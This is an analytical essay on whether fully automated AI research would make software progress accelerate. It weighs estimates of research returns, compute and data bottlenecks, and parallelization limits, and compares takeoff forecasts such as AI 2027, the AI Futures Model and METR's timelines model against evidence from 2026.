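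The main objection to a late rise is that the last tasks are the hardest. Laboratories first automate work that is easy to describe and check, so each further tenth of the work may take longer to automate than the one before. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. People could keep doing a tenth of a laboratory's work for years, and its maximum speedup would stay at tenfold.

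Even if AI does all the human work in a project, other bottlenecks can limit the speedup. If a tenth of the project's original time was spent waiting for experiments to finish, and that wait stays the same, the project can become at most 10 times faster.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Full automation would remove the human share and close the feedback loop. Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with an example in which the available chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

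Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that second pattern continued forever, it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, but physical limits would stop it at some point.

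The general condition also has to account for the chips that experiments need. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. The speed of research is proportional to this labour raised to the power *a*, which is below 1 because the chips available for experiments don't increase with the labour. When *S* doubles, research goes 2^*a* times as fast.

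Meanwhile, improvements get harder to find. If software doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative research input, each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r − a)

The doublings speed up if *a* is greater than 1/*r*, which is the same as

a × r > 1

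This is the earlier condition *r* × *e* × *c* > 1 for the case of full automation. Because *S* is measured by the labour it supplies, *e* × *c* equals *a*.

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, *r* has to exceed about 1.8 for software progress to accelerate. If *r* is 2.5, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If it is 1.2, each takes 22% longer, but progress can still be fast for a while. In that case, if the first doubling took a month, software would double six times in about ten and a half months.

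### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data Forethought found come from the research group Epoch and concern image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

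These figures are calculated as if all the progress came from researchers, although their computing power was growing too. They also leave out improvements that let AI do new things. After allowing for new abilities, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because a software explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware. The lower range already allows for scarce chips, so it should be compared with 1, not 1.8.

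Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
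| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6. Their definition of *r* already includes the labour exponent, so multiplying *r* by 0.55 would count the shortage of chips twice.

Most of the steps are informed guesses, and the result is so close to 1 that an error in any of them could reverse the conclusion. For example, they lowered the figure from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute. They assume that labour accounts for half of research input, so if experiment compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, the cut should have been from 4 to 2, and the final estimate would be about 0.8. They chose a smaller cut because the most informative experiments are nearly as large as a top model's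 training run. As those runs grew, laboratories couldn't do more such experiments even with more chips, so extra chips may have contributed less to past progress than they appear to have.

Newer estimates don't settle the question either. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But they treat compute as a separate obstacle. Multiplying the range by 0.55 gives 0.66 to 1.05, and only the top of that range would sustain the loop.

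Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Their inputs include compute as well as staff, so the return must still be multiplied by the labour exponent, which gives 0.55, well below the threshold. However, they measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, and doubling training efficiency may be worth more than doubling the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden guess that it is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers twice, because the same chips can then train a more capable model. That would raise the product to 1.1, just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

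### Has the loop already closed?

The feedback could become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers got no productivity gain from AI at the time of the older model, and the fourfold gain they reported at the time of the newer one, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, less than the 15% required.

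The true figure is probably lower, because the survey answers were probably too high. Even if the fourfold uplift were real, a labour exponent of 0.55 would make research only about 2.1 times as fast, which is about 5% per point.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point rose towards the end. If researchers had gained the whole fourfold increase over the last eight points, their productivity would have risen by more than 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the average that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now. But they think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out that the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future. Anthropic would have to compare neighbouring models to check the current gain directly.

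### More tasks and more output per chip

The formula with *S* assumes that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by the same assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, how much research it produces per chip on those tasks.

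Efficiency and capability both have to improve for the loop to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit research to the 1/*h* ceiling. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less of their time.

In Tadepalli's model people always keep some tasks, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. The ceiling also depends on how well one task can make up for another. With an elasticity of substitution *σ* between tasks, it is

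(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people still do a share *h* of the work, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast when the elasticity of substitution is 0, and 1/*h*² times as fast when it is 0.5. Leaving people a tenth of the work would therefore limit research to 10 times its original speed in the first case and 100 times in the second.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability and efficiency improvements separately, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of cases led to an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress mattered more than all other factors combined. An explosion followed in 85% of the cases in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

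Tadepalli's high estimate for capability, 3.45, is some evidence against the view that the last tasks left to people will limit overall progress. It uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, so each doubling removes a similar proportion of those left to people. But some tasks may resist automation for reasons other than length, such as the difficulty of judging whether a surprising result is real. The estimate also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If tasks were strict complements and everything else stayed the same, it would fall to about 1.35.

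Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run AI researchers but not those used for experiments and training. If the labour exponent of 0.55 also applied here, the returns on efficiency would fall to about 0.6. The table lists the estimates.

| Source | Returns | Already cut for fixed experiment compute? | Threshold with *a* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, before the cut | 1 to 4 | No | 1.8 |
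| Forethought, after the cut | 0.5 to 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Yes | 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.9 | No | 1.8 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | No | 1.8 |

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

All these thresholds assume an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiment compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

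The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing resources and staff depends on how those resources are measured. Counting raw computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and staff strong substitutes. Counting how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model used, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make experiments and staff strict complements.

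The answers differ because computing became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. When the price of computing power fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies didn't replace those experiments with staff.

If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of chips, and the loop can explode as long as the returns to research exceed 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. The loop could then explode only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

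Neither result is solid. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered the first elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, and so from above 1 to below it. The second result relies on the assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which is based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

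The fixed ratio also means that each company's number of frontier experiments stayed constant in the data. If experiments and staff were strict complements, the researchers hired during that decade would have added nothing. The companies kept hiring, so either the number of experiments grew or extra researchers could achieve something without more experiments.

Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing that experiments need. AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts.

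These savings would help, but some are limited. If bugs and poor designs waste half of a laboratory's experiments, eliminating the waste only doubles the number of useful ones. More efficient algorithms don't necessarily allow more frontier experiments either. Whitfill and Wu note that the same advances make frontier models more powerful, so a frontier-scale experiment still takes as large a share of the chips.

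The most important reply is that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can test ideas at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-off gain. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to keep learning to draw conclusions from ever smaller tests.

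Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more, which is for AI companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be subjective, but they would come from people who weigh researchers against compute every week.

Fixed training compute is a separate problem, because some algorithmic improvements work much better in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining methods improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which is less than half the pace on a logarithmic scale. In a later article on data, Forethought concedes that holding training compute constant might halve *r* and "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for *r* already includes a cut nearly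 that large, so halving it again would be too pessimistic unless the effect is much larger than they thought.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Adding more AI researchers can't shorten work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a research cycle takes three weeks of thinking and one week of running an experiment. If the thinking became instant, the cycle would be four times as fast, but even a million extra researchers would not shorten the week spent on the experiment.

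Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this. They consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour then grows 900-fold, but their model gives a speedup of only about 15. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5. The extra copies contribute only 2.8, because people or AIs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for how much work is lost to this duplication.

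Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such models still overestimate how much adding researchers can speed up progress. In the usual formula, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. He proposes that a field can productively use only a limited number of researchers at any moment. Raising that limit takes better tools for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results, which he calls parallelization technology.

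If those tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only as fast as the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

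AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many agents can work together. Nobody has measured how fast that number would rise afterward. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

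Training runs are the clearest example of a slow step. They can take three months or more, so a laboratory that trained one model after another would get only about four a year. Eth and Davidson expect laboratories to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, a run could take a third as long and still produce a model equivalent to one trained with ten times the original compute.

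Davidson and Houlden accounted for training time in their model by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Typically, software then had to double six times, instead of five, before the pace doubled. Their results hardly changed because they assume that a laboratory can keep shortening its training runs indefinitely. Trammell objects that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and adding more chips of the same speed can't shorten that part of the run.

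Laboratories can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, for example by repeatedly fine-tuning it. Chan and colleagues think this is a plausible workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go.

### Data above the human level

AI has learned mostly from human writing and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Forethought replies that a software explosion doesn't need more data, because better software achieves the same ability with less data as well as less compute.

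Better data are harder to replace. Companies now pay experts to show AI how to do difficult work, but once AI is better than the experts, they can no longer supply what it needs to learn. AI would then have to create its own examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. It would also lack material on any technique it had just invented, whereas today's models learned the current techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs.

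Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues that they wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would slow every step by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of software would have taken 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 6, 5.4 and 4.8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it grew by 20% with each doubling, the same three steps would take 6, 6.5 and 6.9 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady handicap, one being that every new technique starts without a body of human writing about it. But creating useful examples might get harder as the work becomes more advanced. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a related possibility it calls the "Abstraction Barrier", in which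 AI trained mainly on human work is unable to go far beyond human concepts.

Historical estimates of *r* may also be too high if much of what looked like better algorithms was really better data from people, because those gains will be harder to repeat once AI has passed the human level. Forethought points out that in many areas the quality of training data has already been approaching the best that people can provide. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

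A shortage of data may hold back automated AI research less than it holds back AI's other abilities, because an agent can often change some code, run it and see within hours whether the result improved. An agent doing biology research might have to wait for cells to grow.

### What each side has to believe

For the loop to accelerate on fixed chips, the human share of research has to keep shrinking, and AI researchers have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments, shorten their training runs and divide up the work. Software must also be easy enough to improve that, with an exponent of 0.55, doubling cumulative research produces nearly two doublings in the useful labour that the chips supply. The central estimates allow this mainly if better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous.

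A single limit is enough to make the loop fade, but only if it holds even after a great deal of research aimed at removing it. That limit could be a few tasks that AI never learns and that nothing else can make up for, an elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments clearly below 1, or a minimum length for training runs. A bottleneck that exists today doesn't show that the loop will fade, because better software might relax it quickly enough for the loop to continue.

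The two outcomes might look similar for some time. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits, which they guess are about 11 factors of ten away when AI first fully automates research. If *r* started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 after about two of those factors, so progress would accelerate until software was roughly a hundred times as efficient and then begin to slow.

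The quality and supply of chips also won't stay fixed. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would make AI progress accelerate if people didn't intervene. They raise it to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if AI and robots build them too. Someone who expects the software feedback loop to fade could therefore still expect AI progress to accelerate, but more slowly, because new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

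## How takeoff forecasts treat bottlenecks, and how the evidence bears on them

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several other forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. In his essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected that this could happen only if AI sped up almost every part of AI research.

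In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the numbers behind the scenario. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI's help or extra chips, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speedup | Years people would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job, faster and in many copies | 5 | 3.4 |
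| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher's job, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | |

People alone would need well over a century for the three steps. With AI's help, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is about a year.

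### Newman's premises and the replies

Newman argues that AI research involves far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. Staff also collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expects the list to grow as companies train models for fields such as law, where they will need outside experts to judge the results.

Eli Lifland replied that research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, matters most and carries over fairly well between fields. Ryan Greenblatt added that an AI able to replace top researchers could quickly learn whatever else the job required. Newman answered that nobody had published a full account of what goes into making a frontier model, and he had never worked at an AI laboratory, so both sides were relying partly on intuition.

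Newman also expects AI to speed up these activities unevenly. The benchmarks behind the forecast consist mostly of tidy, self-contained programming tasks, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Lifland answered that coding projects lasting months are also vague and hard to check midway, so an AI that mastered them would have most of the skills needed for research.

Later evidence favours Newman on this point. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas.

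If AI speeds up some research activities more than others, the ones it speeds up least limit the overall speedup. Newman imagines 200 activities, of which AI is vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and no better at 10. If those last 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, the work that AI doesn't speed up could take at most 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

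Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this objection in advance. If researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI doesn't speed that up, Amdahl's law limits them to at most twice as many experiments. But if AI chose experiments that were each three times as valuable, progress would triple even if the laboratory ran no more of them.

Newman accepted that better choices could make up for some slow steps, but not all. He also expected AI to learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well. The evidence on that is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in Anthropic's own test on real research sessions, Claude's suggestions rarely beat a researcher's good decisions.

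One commenter asked whether Amdahl's law might point to an even faster takeoff. Suppose people working in parallel could finish 199 of 200 activities in a year, but the other one took them a century. An AI that was a hundred times as fast at the slow activity and half as fast at the others would finish everything in two years. Newman replied that AI research has no single step like that, and the commenter didn't name one.

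Greenblatt's objection was stronger. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do everything the best human researchers do, 30 times as fast. It would therefore finish Newman's ten bottleneck activities 30 times as fast as people, even if it did them no better. An AI that still needed people for those activities would not yet meet this definition.

Newman conceded that he had misread the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of making a model fell outside that role. In a follow-up post he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he reasoned that such demanding milestones should take longer to reach, so his objection is now mainly about when full automation arrives.

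He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, because the AI researchers would have to achieve them with roughly the same chips. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speedup. It could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. If experiments still needed a fifth of the computing power, the speedup would fall to 500-fold.

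### How much a ceiling would slow the scenario

Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians can be used to calculate how much a bottleneck would matter. If the speedup rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, a step that would take people *T* years takes

time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years, which matches their median. The next table repeats the calculation with a ceiling on the speedup.

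| Highest possible research speedup | To superhuman researcher | To superintelligent researcher | To superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 4 months | 4 months | 11 months | 1.6 years |
| 25 | 4 months | 9 months | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 | 5 months | 1.9 years | 9.5 years | 11.8 years |

The ceiling of 100 in Newman's example would only double the length of the takeoff. A ceiling of 10, which would apply if a tenth of the work never got any speedup from AI, would lengthen it to more than a decade. Growth in the supply of chips would probably shorten that.

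The human-only times matter at least as much as the ceiling, and they are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to 1 million years. Newman praised the forecast's thoroughness but pointed out that it builds one intuitive estimate on another, so the final date deserves much less confidence than any single step.

### Coding 100 times as fast, research 5 times as fast

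*AI 2027* assumes that most of the gain from faster coding is lost, although Newman called the forecast a bet against Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

They built up the figure of 5 from several guesses. When code takes almost no time to write, a company can give all its chips to the most important project without leaving them idle between experiments, which they think is worth a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments contributes another factor of 1.2 to 2, and so does catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. Testing more variables at once contributes a factor of up to 1.5. They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The combined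 estimate was 5.8, which they rounded down.

The conversion formulas used for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code give lower figures than the forecast's 5. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding becomes 100 times as fast, research becomes 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, 1.9 times at an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. A commenter who otherwise defends the forecast, replying to a critical post on the newsletter Interconnects, also thought 5 was too high and suggested 3.

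Yet lowering the speedup figure hardly changes the takeoff. If a superhuman coder only doubled the speed of research, the step to a superhuman researcher would take about seven months instead of four. The total delay could be longer, because slower research would also delay the superhuman coder.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways to estimate the speedup from a superhuman researcher. In one, they multiplied guesses for each kind of improvement and got a factor of 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24. One of these starts from informal polls that asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The most relevant poll had six respondents, who worked on AI safety and probably needed less computing power than researchers at the frontier.

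Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated from the polls that researchers working 30 times as fast with the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast, and that having 30 times as many of them would triple that, to about 21 times. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought calculated 15 times for the same increase in labour. The two groups therefore hold similar views about how much a shortage of chips limits AI researchers at the moment of full automation.

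The forecasts differ much more about how fast AI progresses after full automation. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Tom Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation would produce three years of normal AI progress in one year. *AI 2027* fits more than a century of human-only research into a year. The main reason is *r*, the returns to research effort, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4 and Davidson at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson gives too little credit to new abilities. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Similarly, an old training method might never produce what a new one can, however much computing power it had.

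### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues later replaced these calculations with a single model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December. They now forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because they assumed smaller speedups before that point. The forecasts then moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

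The August 2026 update added a way to calculate the date from the coding speedup, how many times as fast AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the speedup minus one doubles at regular intervals until the speedup reaches about 20. If it is *s* today and the doubling time is *d* months,

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂(19 / (s − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which puts the milestone about 21 months after August 2026, in the spring of 2028.

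| Coding speedup in August 2026 | Doubling time of 3.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 months | 26 months | 52 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

If today's speedup is really 1.5, the forecast moves by only one doubling time, while a doubling time twice as long would double the whole wait. Studies of how much AI helps now, including all the evidence that task-level gains shrink, bear mainly on today's speedup, which affects the forecast less than the doubling time does.

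The doubling time comes from weak evidence. Surveys of Anthropic staff put the speedup at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later. After allowing for an unusually strong model, Kokotajlo calculated a doubling time of 3.5 months, then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If staff overstate their gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time is unaffected. But the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the answers aren't strictly comparable.

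Two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds the agreement encouraging. However, the three methods may not be fully independent, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The full model includes several bottlenecks. It treats coding tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.33, close to Demirer and colleagues' figure for stages of software work. It treats research labour and computing power as weaker complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87. Since August, the model has also simulated the time it takes to train a new AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also corrects for unforeseen delays. In a quarter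 of his simulations, he makes the takeoff last at least six months.

All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. A government that slowed them down would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong.

### METR's version with strict bottlenecks

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses assumptions that are mostly unfavourable to fast progress. He assumes that extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage of work on another, and that AI never automates all of the research. His median date for 99% automation is still 2032.

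Kwa's model gives this result, even though it puts Newman's premises in mathematical form, because the automated share of the work, *f*, keeps rising. Researcher uplift equals 1/(1 − *f*), so it rises too. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2.

He then assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable. Effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Each further increase by the same factor raises the share again, to 88%, then 95%, then 98%. With these steps, uplift rises from 2 to 3.7, 8.4, 21 and 56.

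Uplift minus one therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 at every step, which is the same exponential rule that the AI Futures Project uses for coding. At the rate effective compute was growing in January 2026, Kwa's assumptions imply a doubling time of roughly 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, which explains much of the difference between their dates. Kwa's model also covers all of AI research, while an Automated Coder only has to write software.

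Kwa gives labour much less weight than Greenblatt does. In Kwa's model, 99% automation makes research labour effectively a hundred times as plentiful, but research is only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would be with the same chips and no AI. Most of the growth he predicts in research output comes from more computing power. His forecast is therefore good evidence that strict bottlenecks are compatible with near-complete automation in the 2030s, but it is little help in predicting how fast a takeoff would be afterwards. METR presents it as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff.

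### The forecasts beside the evidence

The next table compares what each forecast assumed for a stage comparable to 2026 with later estimates. It uses Greenblatt's conversion formula to derive research speedups and uplifts from METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

| Forecast | Assumption for a stage like 2026 | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Research 1.05 to 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 (Greenblatt, April), 1.8 (Kwa, second quarter), about 2 (Anthropic, October), no significant speedup (Google DeepMind, October) |
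| AI Futures Project, August | Coding 2 times as fast | 4.8 to 23 at Anthropic, if its extra code is as valuable as the old |
| METR, February | Researcher uplift of 1.33 to 2 | 1.55 (Greenblatt, April), 2.5 (Kwa, second quarter), about 3.7 (Anthropic, October) |
| Davidson and Houlden | None, because their forecast starts at full automation | None |

*AI 2027*'s range applies to AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters expected AI to reach that point in 2026. They have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In August they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which by itself would mean an Automated Coder arrives around mid-2027.

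So the forecasters avoided the mistake of treating a large gain in code as an equally large gain in research. If anything, the later estimates for Anthropic suggest that they assumed too small a gain for 2026, although Google DeepMind's report suggests the opposite and METR's estimate for Anthropic has a wide margin of error. Kwa's weight on labour looks particularly low. Even at the top of his range, doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of more than 7.

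The evidence that gains shrink across whole systems constrains estimates of the speedup while people still do part of the work. It suggests that *AI 2027*'s factor of 5 for a superhuman coder is on the high side. But Kwa found that the starting level of automation had only a modest effect on the date he forecast. That date depended most on how quickly greater capability leads to more automation and how quickly software gets harder to improve.

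A study of programmers' output in one year can't measure either of those, or show whether automation will ever be complete. In the AI Futures Model, the automated share of coding follows a curve that would level off at 105%, so AI eventually does all of it. Kwa's curve approaches 100% without reaching it, and someone who agreed with Newman's original argument might set the limit at 90%. All three curves could look much the same in 2026.

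Newman suggested watching how widely AI speeds up research, because AI had already produced large gains on a few tasks by 2025. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that needed only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which by that test is evidence against his view. Google's finding that 88% of code changes still needed repeated human input supports it.

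### Messier research than the forecasts assume

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that much of the work in AI research is hard to turn into a goal that AI can pursue. AI is good at rapid trial and error against a clear score, but Lambert thinks the largest advances came from people who studied the data, built intuitions and made big bets, such as the decision to train GPT-3.

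Lambert's example comes from Tülu 3, a model he worked on. His team added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, and the model unexpectedly got better at mathematics and reasoning. An AI optimising a score for following instructions would have had no reason to look for that effect. Lambert also argues that benchmark scores exaggerate progress because laboratories buy training data that closely resembles the tests.

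The commenter who defended *AI 2027* replied that its largest speedups come only after AI can do all this messy work better than people. The dispute is then about how long that will take. The forecast estimates that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take about 3.4 years with only humans doing the research, and Lambert presumably expects it to take much longer.

Lambert predicted in 2025 that AI would make much progress but "it will not be an obvious acceleration". METR has since found models at Anthropic improving almost twice as fast as before, which is evidence against his prediction. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where he expected AI to do best. AI has also found new mathematical proofs since then, contrary to a complaint he discussed, that AI makes no discoveries. But a computer can't check a hunch about training data the way it can check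 a formal proof.

Lambert also proposed a test based on how companies use their computing power. He reasoned that if research greatly improved later research, companies would shift computing power from serving customers to research. The test is hard to apply because a company might serve more customers to pay for more research.

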